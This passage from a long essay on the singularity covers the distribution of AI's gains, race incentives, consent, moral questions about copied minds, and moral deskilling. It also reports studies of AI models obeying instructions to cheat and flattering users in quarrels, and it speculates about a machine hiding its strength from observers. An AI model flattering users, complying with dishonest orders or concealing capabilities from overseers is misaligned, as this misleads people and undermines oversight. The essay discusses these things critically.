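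| Altman and Pachocki, 2026 | Faster science and growth | "Everyone on Earth" | Society in general | A personal AGI for each person |

Only Good's 1965 paper and Chalmers's article fail both tests, so the complaint is wrong about most of these texts. A narrower complaint is fair, because the means they describe nearly all concern access to AI. None of the texts sets out who should own the machines or what would oblige the owners to share, the questions that matter most in the economists' models. Seven famous texts are a small sample, though, and the economists who write about the singularity discuss little except who gains.

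### One large sum

The simplest explanation is that writers tend to add all the benefits into one total. I. J. Good cited an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world. He suggested valuing an ultraintelligent machine at a million times as much, a "megakeynes", though he admitted that he didn't know whether the value would be positive or negative. That total would have been about £30 million for each of the 3.3 billion people then alive if it were divided equally, but it would be the same if one company kept all of it.

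Writers who start from the danger of extinction can easily overlook the question of who benefits. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion*, argue that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value and that a controlled one "would benefit humanity enormously". Because extinction would affect everyone, it is natural to describe the alternative as good for everyone. But everyone could survive a controlled explosion and the resulting wealth could still be divided very unequally. The word "controlled" also doesn't specify who has control, so an explosion controlled by a dictator would qualify.

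Economists have a respectable defence for counting total gains without asking who receives them. By the Kaldor–Hicks test, a change is an improvement if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Altman relies on something similar when he says that the world will get rich so quickly that people can consider policies they could never afford before. However, the test doesn't require the winners to pay the losers anything. Good, a statistician, and Chalmers, a philosopher, have a better excuse because they may reasonably leave economics to economists, but people who run AI companies can't use that excuse.

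### If it is bound to happen

Belief that the singularity is inevitable can make it seem pointless to ask who will benefit. Fisher and Severini distinguish writers who think AI will probably transform society from those who think it must. Vinge belonged to the second group in 1993, when he wrote that if the singularity can happen, it will, and Kurzweil called it humanity's "destiny". If nobody could prevent superintelligence, there would be little point in debating whether it should come, but all the more reason to ask who would benefit, because its ownership would still depend on laws and bargains.

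How the gains are divided may even determine whether the singularity is inevitable. Vinge expected competition to defeat any ban. Suppose two countries each choose between racing to build superintelligence and holding back. The invented numbers below show what one country receives in each case.

| | Both hold back | It races alone | It holds back alone | Both race | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
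| Large prize | 10 | 12 | 0 | 3 | Race |
| Smaller prize | 10 | 8 | 0 | 3 | Hold back if over 60% sure that the other will |
| Large prize, with a third going to the loser | 10 | 8 | 4 | 3 | Hold back |

The top row is Vinge's case, where racing is better whatever the other country does. In the middle row, the better choice depends on what each country expects the other to do. If *p* is the chance that the other holds back, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 8*p* + 3(1 − *p*), so holding back is better when *p* is above 0.6. If both countries believed a race was inevitable, they would both race. Fisher and Severini make the same point about companies, arguing that the belief that AI will transform everything creates pressure to be first.

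The prize is as large in the bottom row as in the top row, but the winner has to share it. Winning alone is now worth less than both countries holding back, and losing is no longer a disaster, so neither country gains by racing. Sharing is difficult to enforce, because the winner might be too powerful for anyone to collect from. Still, someone who accepts Vinge's premise about competition has a reason to work on sharing first.

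In *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, published in The New Atlantis, the political scientist Charles Rubin calls it an obviously thin argument to say that "they" will do it if "we" don't. He grants that refusing may be hard, especially if most people come to want what the machines offer. But as long as refusal is possible, he thinks it makes sense to examine the promised benefits before discussing the machinery that might deliver them.

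### A pattern of salvation

Some scholars trace the singularity to religion. *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) summarises Robert Geraci's thesis that Moravec and Kurzweil took over the structure of Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing. In both, the world is divided into good and evil or into mind and body, and people feel alienated in it because their bodies are weak and mortal. A glorious new world will replace it, which people will enter in transformed bodies or, for Moravec and Kurzweil, as minds uploaded into machines. Geraci also finds a counterpart to the thousand-year reign of Christ in the belief that technology will first create a paradise on Earth and only later do away with biological life.

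Reading the singularity as a form of apocalyptic religion explains the size of the hopes much better than it explains the silence about who benefits. Nobody rations anything in paradise, which might explain why shares go unmentioned, but the older apocalypses are intensely concerned with who gets in, and a faithful copy would be too. The Book of Revelation ends by separating those whose names are in the book of life from those who go into the lake of fire. Geraci and Robinson also describe the Panacea Society, whose members waited in the English town of Bedford for Christ's return. People without money or social position could join only as servants.

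Rubin's essay better explains how the question of who benefits gets skipped. When Kurzweil writes that "we will be software", the meaning of "we" shifts from living people to their machine successors. Moravec justifies this shift by saying that a person is a pattern, so whatever preserves the pattern preserves the person, and "the rest is jelly". Rubin replies that a machine with perfect memory, new senses and vastly faster thought would be about as close to the original person as an adult is to the baby in an old photograph. If he is right, the person who expected immortality dies and someone else receives it.

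The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made a harsher charge in 2024, as Fisher and Severini report. They argued that this kind of optimism is based less on science than on a political ideology friendly to authoritarianism and eugenics. Good's 1962 essay gives them some historical support, since he wrote that if machine intelligence reached a limit, the main hope of explosive progress would lie in "specially bred men and women".

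An argument's origin does not make it false. I. J. Good's reasoning that a better designer can design a better machine does not depend on his views about breeding people, so anyone who rejects it has to find the faulty step. A prediction that resembles a religious promise can also be true. The eradication of smallpox would once have sounded like a miracle, and it happened. Still, the resemblance is a good reason to look for wishful thinking, especially when someone predicts that immortality will arrive within their own lifetime.

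### The interest of the seller

Another suspicion, that companies describe AI as a gift to humanity because they are selling it, poorly explains why writers often skip the question of who benefits. Good, Vinge and Chalmers had no AI to sell, and Amodei and Altman, who run AI companies, say more about how the benefits would be distributed than Good or Chalmers did.

Commercial interest better explains Altman and Pachocki's choice of remedy. If sharing the benefits means giving everyone access, then sharing them fully would require OpenAI to have eight billion users. Altman and Pachocki want people to have "an opportunity for a meaningful share" of the prosperity, which is weaker than wanting them to have a share. A personal AGI would help its user a great deal, but the user would own no part of the company and have little say if the company raised the price.

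Their main example, the arrival of electricity in rural America, shows what their remedy leaves out. They acknowledge that the benefits reached people unevenly. In the mid-1930s, about nine in ten American city homes had electricity, but only about one in ten farms did, because private utilities saw little profit in running lines to scattered customers. The technology had existed for half a century by 1935, when the federal government began lending money to customer-owned cooperatives that built the lines, and most farms got power after that.

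A seller's argument can be as sound as anyone else's, and people can judge it by checking its premises. The seller's interest matters when they have to take a claim on trust. Suppose a company would call its product hugely beneficial 95% of the time if it were, and 90% of the time if it weren't. Someone who thought the claim was 50% likely to be true should raise that only to about 51% after hearing the company make it. Altman's remark that AI will be "awesome for the world" is evidence of roughly this strength.

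By the same reasoning, a company's warning that its own product is dangerous should count for more, because it seems to go against the company's interest. The investor Marc Andreessen disputes that it does. Fisher and Severini quote him calling some of the executives who warn about AI "self-interested opportunists" who would profit if regulation kept new competitors out. That could be true of some executives, but it can't explain warnings from academics or from employees who risk their jobs. Andreessen also invests in AI, so his accusation calls for the same caution as Altman's enthusiasm.

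### Who agreed to the risk?

Bostrom's comparison of superintelligence with risky surgery leaves out consent. A surgeon needs the patient's agreement, and if one patient refuses, another can still have the operation. With superintelligence, a few companies and governments decide for everybody, including people who would refuse and people who have never heard of the choice.

People who face the same danger may also have very different reasons to accept it. In the earlier example where output rose tenfold and the labour share fell to 3%, the average owner's income rose 24-fold and the average worker's halved. For a person whose consumption after success would be *c* times its current level, the break-even calculation with relative risk aversion of 2 puts the highest chance of extinction worth accepting at 1 − 5/(6 − 1/*c*).

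| Person | Consumption after success | Highest risk of extinction worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| Average owner | 24 times as much | 16% |
| Anyone, if all gained equally | 10 times as much | 15% |
| Someone who gains modestly | Twice as much | 9% |
| Average worker | Half as much | None |

On these terms, the worker should refuse even a perfectly safe singularity unless it brought something besides income, such as a cure. So not everybody would accept the 15% risk calculated by averaging everybody's gains.

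The people who build AI may also weigh the gamble differently from the people exposed to it. Someone who expects great discoveries soon has more reason to accept danger to get them. Developers may well be right to expect them, since they know the technology best, but they also chose to work on it and their pay depends on it. Their technical knowledge also doesn't settle how much danger other people should accept. Fisher and Severini observe that political leaders often defer to AI experts, and that studies find the public poorly understands how AI works. But they argue that predictions about AI's effect on society depend largely on beliefs about history and technological change, so more kinds of people should count as experts.

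Many people outside the AI companies are uneasy about how fast AI is developing. They may use it every day and not want it to stop, but their unease makes it hard for the companies to claim public approval for their present speed. Altman and Pachocki write that societies should shape the future and that the world should be able to slow frontier development when needed. In the same document, they say AI may be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028, a timetable that no public body has voted on.

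Opponents could ask a court to halt development, for example by arguing that it is an unfair business practice. A court can decide whether a company has broken the law, but it is poorly suited to finding out whether the public accepts a risk.

People who want to halt AI development also face the problem of consent. A patient whose disease AI might cure has not agreed to wait, and a worldwide ban would be imposed on that patient just as development is imposed on everyone else. No policy could win unanimous agreement, and governments routinely impose smaller risks without asking everyone affected, for example when they license power stations. But they do so through laws that voters can change, and usually with compensation for people who are harmed. No such procedure covers most of the people at risk from superintelligence, because the roughly 96% of humanity living outside the United States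 have no say through American elections and courts.

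## Would human morality still apply?

Asking who agreed to the risk assumes that people are easy to tell apart and count. Vinge thought this would no longer be true after the singularity, and concluded that the new era would be "simply too different to fit into the classical frame of good and evil". He argued that this frame rests on the idea of isolated, unchanging minds that communicate through narrow channels such as speech. After the singularity, he thought, minds could copy parts of themselves, merge with others and grow or shrink to suit the problem at hand, and they would exchange thoughts far faster than speech allows.

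Vinge thought this would be true even if everything went well. He expected that a person who lived for ever without growing mentally would, after a few thousand years, be repeating themselves like a tape loop, while one who kept growing would eventually feel little kinship with the person they had once been.

The first premise exaggerates how separate and unchanging human minds are. People forget things, change their convictions and grow old, and morality still applies to them. One contributor to an online debate about Vinge's ideas (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998) pointed out that companies already merge, split and recombine, and make things no single person fully understands. Legal obligations can survive such changes, since a company that absorbs another normally takes on its debts. Copying and merging minds might therefore call for new rules without making good and evil obsolete.

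### One person, a thousand copies

Suppose Anna borrows £1,000 from a friend and promises to repay it. She also kills someone, a crime that carries a sentence of 20 years in prison. A machine then destroys her brain while scanning it, and a computer runs a thousand copies of her. Each copy remembers the promise and the killing. Later two of the copies merge into one mind with both sets of memories, which leaves 999.

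The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) considered a simpler case, in which he divides into two people. He cannot be both, because they are different people, and one may be asleep while the other is awake. There is also no reason why he should be one rather than the other. Parfit concluded that he would be neither, but that his relation to each would contain everything that matters in survival. What matters is psychological connection, the links of memory, character and intention that join a person to their past. Each copy has as many of these links to Anna as Anna herself would have had the next morning.

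On this view, copying Anna does not cancel her debt. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, note that the law already holds people responsible for what they did long ago, and that copies may be more closely related to each other than a person is to their distant past self. All the copies could owe the £1,000 jointly, so the friend could collect it from any of them, but only once.

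Other promises would be harder to keep or to interpret. If Anna had promised to keep a secret, a thousand people would now have to keep it. If each had a 0.1% chance of letting it slip, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of them did. And if she had promised to be faithful to her husband, the promise would not settle whether he now has a thousand wives, one or none.

Punishment is harder still. Pummer (2014), in *Does Division Multiply Desert?*, imagines a killer whose two brain hemispheres surgeons transplant into separate bodies. The killer has already reformed and punishing him would benefit nobody, so the only reason to punish him is that he deserves it. If just one hemisphere had survived, the resulting person would have deserved the full punishment. It seems that another person's existence cannot change what someone deserves, so both people must deserve the full punishment.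 But it also seems that dividing a person cannot double the total punishment deserved. Anyone who accepts that such division is possible has to give up one of these beliefs, or the belief that people deserve punishment in this sense at all, and every option looks bad when there are a thousand copies.

| Rule | Prison time for each copy | Total | Objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every copy serves the full sentence | 20 years | 20,000 years | Copying alone multiplies the punishment |
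| The copies share the sentence | About a week | 20 years | A killer can get off with a week in prison |
| A lottery picks one copy | 20 years for one, none for the rest | 20 years | 999 equally guilty people go free |
| Nobody serves it | None | None | Copying wipes out guilt |

People who think that only the offender can deserve punishment, and who agree with Parfit that none of the copies is Anna, have to choose the last row. John Locke's theory points to the first row. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics*, Locke held people accountable only for actions that their own consciousness reaches, and all thousand copies remember the killing. But on that theory, Anna could have escaped punishment by deleting the memory before the scan.

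Punishment meant to prevent crime adapts more easily. Courts could restrain every copy that remained dangerous, and lawmakers could set penalties so that nobody gained by copying themselves. However, Bostrom and Shulman point out that personal punishment does not deter minds that are willing to sacrifice themselves for a group. Courts might instead have to act against the group's goals, or against whoever created such minds.

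The merger causes a different problem. Suppose one of the two copies committed fraud after the copying and the other was innocent. Punishing the merged mind would punish an innocent person, but sparing it would let a guilty one go. *D. Parfit's Reductionism's Challenges to Criminal Law Theories* argues that the main theories of criminal law can accommodate identity as a matter of degree. That helps with an offender who has changed greatly in forty years, but not with the merged mind, which is closely connected to both copies. The law could make anyone who merges liable for both parties' debts and fines, as with companies, but it could not make the innocent copy guilty, so the ordinary concept of blame fails here.

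Suppose that, before the scan, Anna also agreed that her copies would do dangerous work. Each copy would remember agreeing but should still be able to refuse, just as a patient who has consented to surgery can change her mind before the operation. No copy should be able to consent for the others. This extends a familiar rule. The more serious problem is that copying weakens the protection that consent provides. Employers have to offer tolerable terms because most people refuse intolerable ones. If 999 copies refused and one accepted, an employer could copy that one a million times and hire nobody else. Bostrom and Shulman warn that this could create an enormous exploited underclass whose members had all agreed to their treatment. They would avoid creating minds that are likely to be miserable, even if those minds would approve of having been created.

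*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) suggests that people who copy themselves might have to share their vote with the copies. Each of Anna's copies would have a thousandth of a vote, and two that merged would have two thousandths, so neither copying nor merging could swing an election. But after fifty years, a copy with her own home, job and opinions would still have only a thousandth as much say as her neighbour. The paper also proposes that a mind's origin should not affect its moral status. If so, unequal votes would be a practical safeguard against mass copying, and minds with equal moral status would not always have equal votes.

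Vinge was therefore right about concepts that depend on counting people or telling them apart. *Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"*, an online critique, goes further, objecting that Bostrom and Shulman are adapting human rights to a world where the categories behind those rights will not survive. That is plausible for "one person, one vote" but not for the ban on torture, which requires only a being that can suffer. Torturing one of the copies would be as wrong as torturing Anna, whether or not the copy is Anna.

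Vinge expected that some ethics would still apply, and thought it might include rules that distinguish self from others by bandwidth, the amount of information that passes between minds each second. Under such rules, two copies who shared every thought would count as one person, and would become two as the link between them narrowed. But bandwidth cannot be the whole test. If a powerful mind forced a wide channel into a woman's brain in order to control her, she would count as part of that mind, and its abuse of her would count as self-discipline. Ruling this out requires asking whether she consented to the connection, and consent is a concept from the old morality.

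### Who would be left to judge?

Anna's copies still have her conscience, but in *The Abolition of Man* (1943), C. S. Lewis warned about technology that would change conscience itself. He argued that the power to remake human nature would belong to a few "Conditioners", who would decide what everyone after them valued. Because they would see conscience as something to design, they could not rely on it to choose a design, and would have only their own impulses to guide them.

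Jürgen Habermas, in *The Future of Human Nature* (2001), worried about parents who choose their child's genes. A daughter can challenge her upbringing and reject parts of it, but she can't do the same with her genetic design. She may therefore stop seeing herself as the author of her own life and as the equal of the people who designed her. Francis Fukuyama's *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) argued that human rights rest on a shared human nature, so altering it could destroy the basis for treating people as equals.

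Charles Rubin makes a similar point about machine successors in The New Atlantis. The lemur-like ancestor of human beings could not have imagined a good human life, and would react to our world with fear and confusion. He thinks people are in the same position when they consider a world of intelligent machines. Defenders of that world have to describe it in terms that appeal to humans, but its inhabitants might not care about anything that humans find appealing.

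Transhumanists, who want to use technology to extend human abilities, reply that human nature is a poor standard because it includes cruelty as well as love. In "In Defense of Posthuman Dignity" (2005), Bostrom argued that modified people could have dignity too, and that respecting them need not mean respecting unmodified people less. The lemur is also a weak comparison because it could not evaluate any way of life, including its own.

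This reply works better against Fukuyama than against Lewis. Patients whose memory has been improved can still judge the result with their original conscience, but patients whose conscience has been redesigned cannot. Suppose a pill made parents indifferent to their children and glad that they had taken it. Their gladness would not be evidence that they had done the right thing, because the pill would have caused it either way. Bostrom and Shulman recognise this danger and suggest storing earlier versions of a digital mind, which could examine later changes and veto them. They also advise against permanent choices that might remove the wish to reverse them.

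Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, gives an example of what such a veto could do. A young Russian nobleman who expects to inherit land signs a document giving it to the peasants. Only his wife can revoke it, and he makes her promise not to, even if he asks her to when he is older. Years later, he has lost his ideals and asks her to revoke it. She feels bound to the young man she promised, who no longer exists to release her. If the couple were digital minds, she could restore a stored copy of him and ask. But the young man would know less than the older one, and his permanent veto would block moral learning as well as corruption.

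Habermas's worry applies directly to machines, because people choose or shape machines' motives. Bostrom and Shulman think designing a machine's motives is not generally wrong. In their earlier paper, though, they ask whether it would be objectionable to engineer new minds to support human privileges, and compare this with engineering a child's character. The worry can't be dismissed on the grounds that an unbuilt machine has no wishes to override, because an embryo has none either.

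### Would smarter minds be better ones?

If more intelligent minds come to shape the future, it matters whether their intelligence makes them morally better. Chalmers contrasts the views of the philosophers David Hume and Immanuel Kant. Hume thought that values are independent of reason, so a system could have any level of intelligence and value anything. Kant thought that a fully rational being would also be fully moral. If Kant is right, and greater intelligence brings greater rationality, an intelligence explosion would bring a "morality explosion". Chalmers leans towards Hume's view but is not certain. He adds that Kant may have meant a kind of rationality that already includes morality, and that an extremely intelligent machine might lack this kind of rationality.

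Bostrom later called the Humean view of AI the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. For example, a programmer could make a chess program play to lose by reversing the sign of the scores it gives to positions, and it would search for bad moves as skilfully as it used to search for good ones. But the thesis is about what is possible, not which goals a particular method of building AI will produce. Chalmers also notes that advanced AI, unlike a chess program, might not keep its goals separate from its reasoning.

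The AI researcher J. Storrs Hall, in *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, is much more hopeful. He expects machines to become wiser and better than people. They could lack the human instinct to obey authority, study all of moral philosophy, and live long enough to suffer the consequences of dishonesty. As evidence that honesty pays, he cites World Bank figures that put wealth in rich countries at about $439,000 a person, of which some $353,000 consists of education, skills and institutions such as the rule of law. He also says criminals tend to be less intelligent than other people.

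This evidence comes from societies where cheats need other people's cooperation and the police can catch them. It suggests that intelligent people see the advantages of behaving well under those conditions, but not that they would behave well if those conditions were absent.

Hall's argument from trade has the same weakness. In his example, a skilled worker can make eight widgets or four "doohickeys" an hour, while Joe can make only one of either. Joe spends eight hours making doohickeys and exchanges all eight for 12 widgets. This saves Joe four hours of work and the skilled worker half an hour, so even a far more productive machine would gain from trading with people. But if the skilled worker were a thousand times faster, the worker's saving would shrink to 1.8 seconds a day, and a machine might gain more by taking the land and energy Joe uses. The example compares trading with Joe only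 to ignoring him, so it doesn't show that trading is better than robbing him. Hall admits that large differences in ability could remove the pressure to cooperate.

Even a morality explosion might be bad for people. Chalmers says supermoral machines would presumably be benign. But Shulman and Bostrom describe digital minds that would get far more well-being than humans from the same resources. A simple utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, would give these minds everything and let humanity die out once people were no longer useful. Shulman and Bostrom prefer a compromise in which people keep 0.01% of the resources, which would barely reduce total well-being. Like other plans for sharing the gains, this compromise works only if the strongest party keeps to it.

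Some researchers want to build good values into AI from the start, an aim that Yudkowsky called "Friendly AI". The New Atlantis' *The Problem with 'Friendly' Artificial Intelligence*, a response to another essay by Rubin, quotes Yudkowsky's early definition of a friendly machine as one that does what people ask without causing involuntary pain, death, bodily alteration or "violation of personal environment". In one of its examples, a robot is babysitting a child who wants ice cream. To be sure of doing the right thing, the robot would have to settle questions about nutrition, psychology and parenting. In a harder case, a robot sees a gunman about to shoot someone, and it will violate the definition whether it shoots the gunman or does nothing. More computing power would not resolve such dilemmas, because people disagree about the value of the outcomes as well as about what will happen.

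This is a good objection to any promise of infallible machines, but a weaker one to machines that are merely good, since human babysitters manage without solving ethics. However, parents can dismiss a bad babysitter, and people might be unable to dismiss a superintelligence. The essay also argues that a being without longings like ours could not understand us or be our friend. That may be true of friendship, but a machine could treat people well without being their friend, as a good doctor does.

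### Why would the strong be kind?

Vinge remembered hearing in the 1960s of a "Meta-Golden Rule" that I. J. Good had proposed, though he could not find the source. He paraphrased it as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." He called the idea wonderful and paradoxical, and said most of his friends did not believe it because the benefit of following it is so hard to explain.

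People who follow the ordinary Golden Rule often benefit, because others can return their kindness. Under Good's rule, the reward would have to come from someone other than the recipient. Suppose a machine loses 1 unit by being kind to people and would gain 10 if a more powerful machine were kind to it. Being kind is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of receiving kindness by more than ten percentage points. For that, the more powerful machine would have to notice how the weaker one treats people and care about it. The most powerful machine would gain nothing from following the rule, because it has no superior to reward it.

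The machine might not know that it was the most powerful, though. Chalmers suggests that developers test AI in a virtual world and hide that they are watching. A machine that suspected this might behave well in case its observers rewarded kindness, but it could not be sure what they wanted. In his later reply to critics, Chalmers discusses the philosopher Jesse Prinz's suggestion that people are living in a simulation whose creators will probably destroy them before they become a threat. If the machine's observers were like those creators, it would be safer for the machine to look weak than to be kind.

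Bostrom and Shulman give a better reason to treat weak machines well: powerful digital minds may one day judge humanity by how it treated their predecessors. This reason applies only if the weak may later become strong, so it would not persuade a superintelligence to treat people well if they could never catch up.

Hanson argues that whether AI systems obey the law matters more than whether they share human values. Chalmers replies that a much more powerful system with different values would have little incentive to obey human laws, and that its own laws might protect people no better than ours protect ants. Basing morality on bargaining power would not help the weak either, and Shulman and Bostrom say that doing so comes perilously close to "might makes right".

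Still, people sometimes protect animals that can never repay them. Vinge thought that if humans followed Good's rule, this would be some evidence that such kindness is plausible in the universe. The evidence so far is mixed, because countries that ban dogfighting also allow factory farming. People protect dogs because they care about them, not because dogs have bargained for it. If machines are similar, people's best chance of good treatment is to influence what machines care about while people still can.

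### Untrue, or merely ignored?

The claim that human morality would end with the singularity can mean that moral judgements would stop being true, or that nobody would live by them. If a superintelligence ignored people's interests, that would be no reason to think their interests had stopped mattering, just as an army's victory does not make its massacre of a village right. Even someone who believes that values depend on what people care about can judge such a world bad by the values they hold now.

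Vinge's argument about copying and merging minds shows at most that some moral concepts would have nothing left to apply to, not that morality would become untrue. "Honour your father and mother" would not apply to a being without parents, but that would not make it false. Whether anyone would live by morality depends on who has power and what they care about. Even if no one copied or merged minds and no machine opposed them, people could abandon morality if they lost the habit of judging for themselves.

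## Could people survive but lose virtue and conscience?

The habit of judging for oneself comes from practice, according to one of the oldest theories of how people become good. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle compares virtue to a craft. People become just by acting justly and brave by facing danger, just as they become builders by building and harpists by playing the harp. Practical wisdom, the ability to see what a situation calls for, also takes years of experience. He remarks that a young person can be good at mathematics but not practically wise.

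Virtue has to be practised in real situations. A boy learns honesty by telling the truth when a lie would be convenient, and patience by helping his little sister with her shoes. Such situations involve a choice, a consequence and usually somebody who depends on the outcome. Even without being hostile, machines could remove the choice by deciding for him, the consequence by repairing all his mistakes, and his sister's need for his help by looking after her. However, Aristotle adds that people become bad builders by building, too. Looking after others likewise makes some people kind and others callous, so machines that took over this work would also remove occasions for vice.

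### From advice to deference

In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor (2014) applied the concept of deskilling, which comes from the study of factory work, to moral character. Machines had made many craftsmen's skills worthless, and she argued that new technology could do the same to moral skills, such as noticing that someone is hurt. Virtue requires these skills, but they are not enough, since a swindler may also read people's feelings well. If people lose the occasions to practise them, they cannot develop virtue. Her examples were automated weapons, new media and social robots.

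In *The AI Mirror* (2024), Vallor compares AI to a mirror because it learns from records of what people have already said and done. People who mistake the reflection for a wiser mind may let AI settle questions that people have never answered.

Vallor doesn't oppose technology. Santa Clara University's *Virtue ethics on the cusp of virtual reality* quotes her as calling it "absolutely incoherent" to be both human and anti-technology. In her 2014 paper she acknowledged that the same devices could build moral skill, but thought market and cultural forces were not pushing them that way. Green, in *Artificial intelligence decision making and moral deskilling*, likewise expects people to lose the skill of making moral decisions unless they work to keep it.

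A nurse on night duty may have to care for an old man with dementia who keeps climbing out of bed. He might fall and break a hip, but he hates the bed rails and begs her to let him walk. She has to weigh his safety against his freedom, and to guess whether he is frightened, in pain or only bored.

The hospital then installs a system that recommends what to do. At first the nurse decides before looking at the recommendation. When the two differ she works out why, and her judgement may well improve. Later, on busy nights, she looks at the recommendation first and asks only whether it seems reasonable, which it nearly always does. After a few years she just follows it. Then the hospital, under pressure from its insurer, adjusts the system to prevent more falls, and it starts to recommend rails for almost everyone. The nurse no longer has her own judgement to compare with it, and a younger colleague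 who trained with the system never had one.

Some invented numbers show why the hospital might not notice.

| Who decides | Bad decisions per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| The nurse alone, at first | 100 |
| The system alone | 50 |
| The system, with a nurse who catches 30 of its mistakes | 20 |
| The system, with a nurse who always agrees | 50 |
| The nurse alone, after years of agreeing | 200 |

Because the nurse defers to the system, bad decisions have risen from 20 to 50, but patients still do better than they did before the system came. If each check takes ten minutes, preventing those 30 extra bad decisions takes her 167 hours, or more than five hours each. A short-staffed manager will be tempted to drop the checks. The figure of 200 becomes apparent only when the system fails.

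### Evidence from hospitals

The nearest measurements come from medicine, and they concern doctors' skill at spotting growths more than their conscience. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, takes its main evidence of lost skill from a Polish study of colonoscopy. Nineteen experienced doctors had started using AI that marks possible growths on the screen. Researchers compared the colonoscopies these doctors did without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The share in which they found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

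The researchers did not assign anyone at random, so a change in the patients could explain part of the fall. Venet Osmani, a clinical AI expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against blaming AI alone.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues found no such loss in a Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026). They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9% of patients before, 39.5% with the AI and 36.3% afterwards. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant difference between the before and after rates. The experienced doctors' rate was 28.3% before, 26.7% with the AI and 27.2%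 afterwards.

The two studies conflict less than they seem. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the margin of error runs from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two, so they could have lost almost as much skill as the Polish doctors. AI may also help beginners learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that trainees who had learned with AI went on to perform better colonoscopies, though the study included only six doctors.

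Deference is easier to demonstrate than lost skill. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to win their trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. In another experiment, wrong advice misled doctors about as much whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

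Sánchez suggests that it matters how much work it takes to check an answer. A doctor can check a marked spot on a screen in a moment, but checking a whole diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. In one trial, doctors scored 76% on difficult cases with GPT-4's help and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors may not have been able to tell when to trust it. Checking the nurse's decision about the bed rails is more like checking a diagnosis than checking a spot on a screen.

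All this is a long way from a singularity, since the colonoscopy software does one narrow job and doctors still do everything else. A nurse's loss of moral judgement would also be harder to detect and correct than a doctor's loss of skill, because a biopsy can show whether the doctor was right and no comparable test exists for moral judgement.

### Cheating through a machine

Delegation can also make people feel less answerable, even if they lose no skill. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), participants were paid one cent per point for reporting ten private die rolls. Honest reporting would earn about 35 cents, and always reporting a six would earn 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, while others had a machine report them.

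| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| In person | 95% |
| By giving the machine a rule for each roll | About 75% |
| By choosing example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| By setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

People cheated more when their instructions to the machine were vaguer. Someone who turns a dial towards profit never has to tell the machine to lie. The last figure probably overstates the dishonesty, because it counts anyone who moved the dial a single notch away from accuracy as a partial cheat, and some of them may not have thought they were cheating. But people were less honest even when they gave the machine explicit rules, which the researchers had not expected.

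In a later experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human and machine agents. There was no evidence that they asked the machines to cheat more. When told to cheat fully, about half of the human agents refused, although they would have earned more by obeying, while the AI models nearly always obeyed. Explicit prohibitions made the models obey less often but seldom stopped them from obeying altogether.

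People who refuse improper orders protect everyone else. A clerk may refuse to backdate a document and a soldier may refuse to fire on a crowd, and superiors who expect a refusal may never give the order. If machines did these jobs obediently, society would lose that protection even if the people giving orders were no worse than before.

The stakes in these experiments were a few cents, and the models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old. The researchers also did not test whether people became less honest after cheating through a machine, as Aristotle's theory would predict if they did it often. Delegation can even make people behave better. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports more cooperation when people let artificial agents play for them in a game where players try to avert a shared loss.

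### Advice that takes the user's side

Apologising and forgiving need practice too, and many people now ask chatbots about their quarrels. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models sided with the writer 51% of the time when given 2,000 posts from an online forum whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

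The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, people imagined a quarrel in which they were in the wrong and read either a flattering reply or a candid one. In the third, they discussed a real quarrel of their own with a flattering or a candid chatbot. The table compares those who got flattery with those who got candour.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the quarrel |
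|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or neutral style | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real quarrel, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The effect was smallest in the most realistic experiment. Neither a warm style nor the label changed the effect significantly, so a flattering friend might do just as much harm, though few friends flatter as consistently or are available at all hours. One possible explanation, given in an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), is that the flattering replies mentioned the other person less often.

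The experiments show that flattering chatbot replies make people less willing to apologise than candid ones do. They cannot show that chatbots make people less willing to apologise than they would be with no advice, because every participant got advice of some kind, and a candid chatbot might do some good. Participants trusted the flattering replies more and rated them more highly, which gives companies a reason to supply them. Vallor worried about this kind of market pressure.

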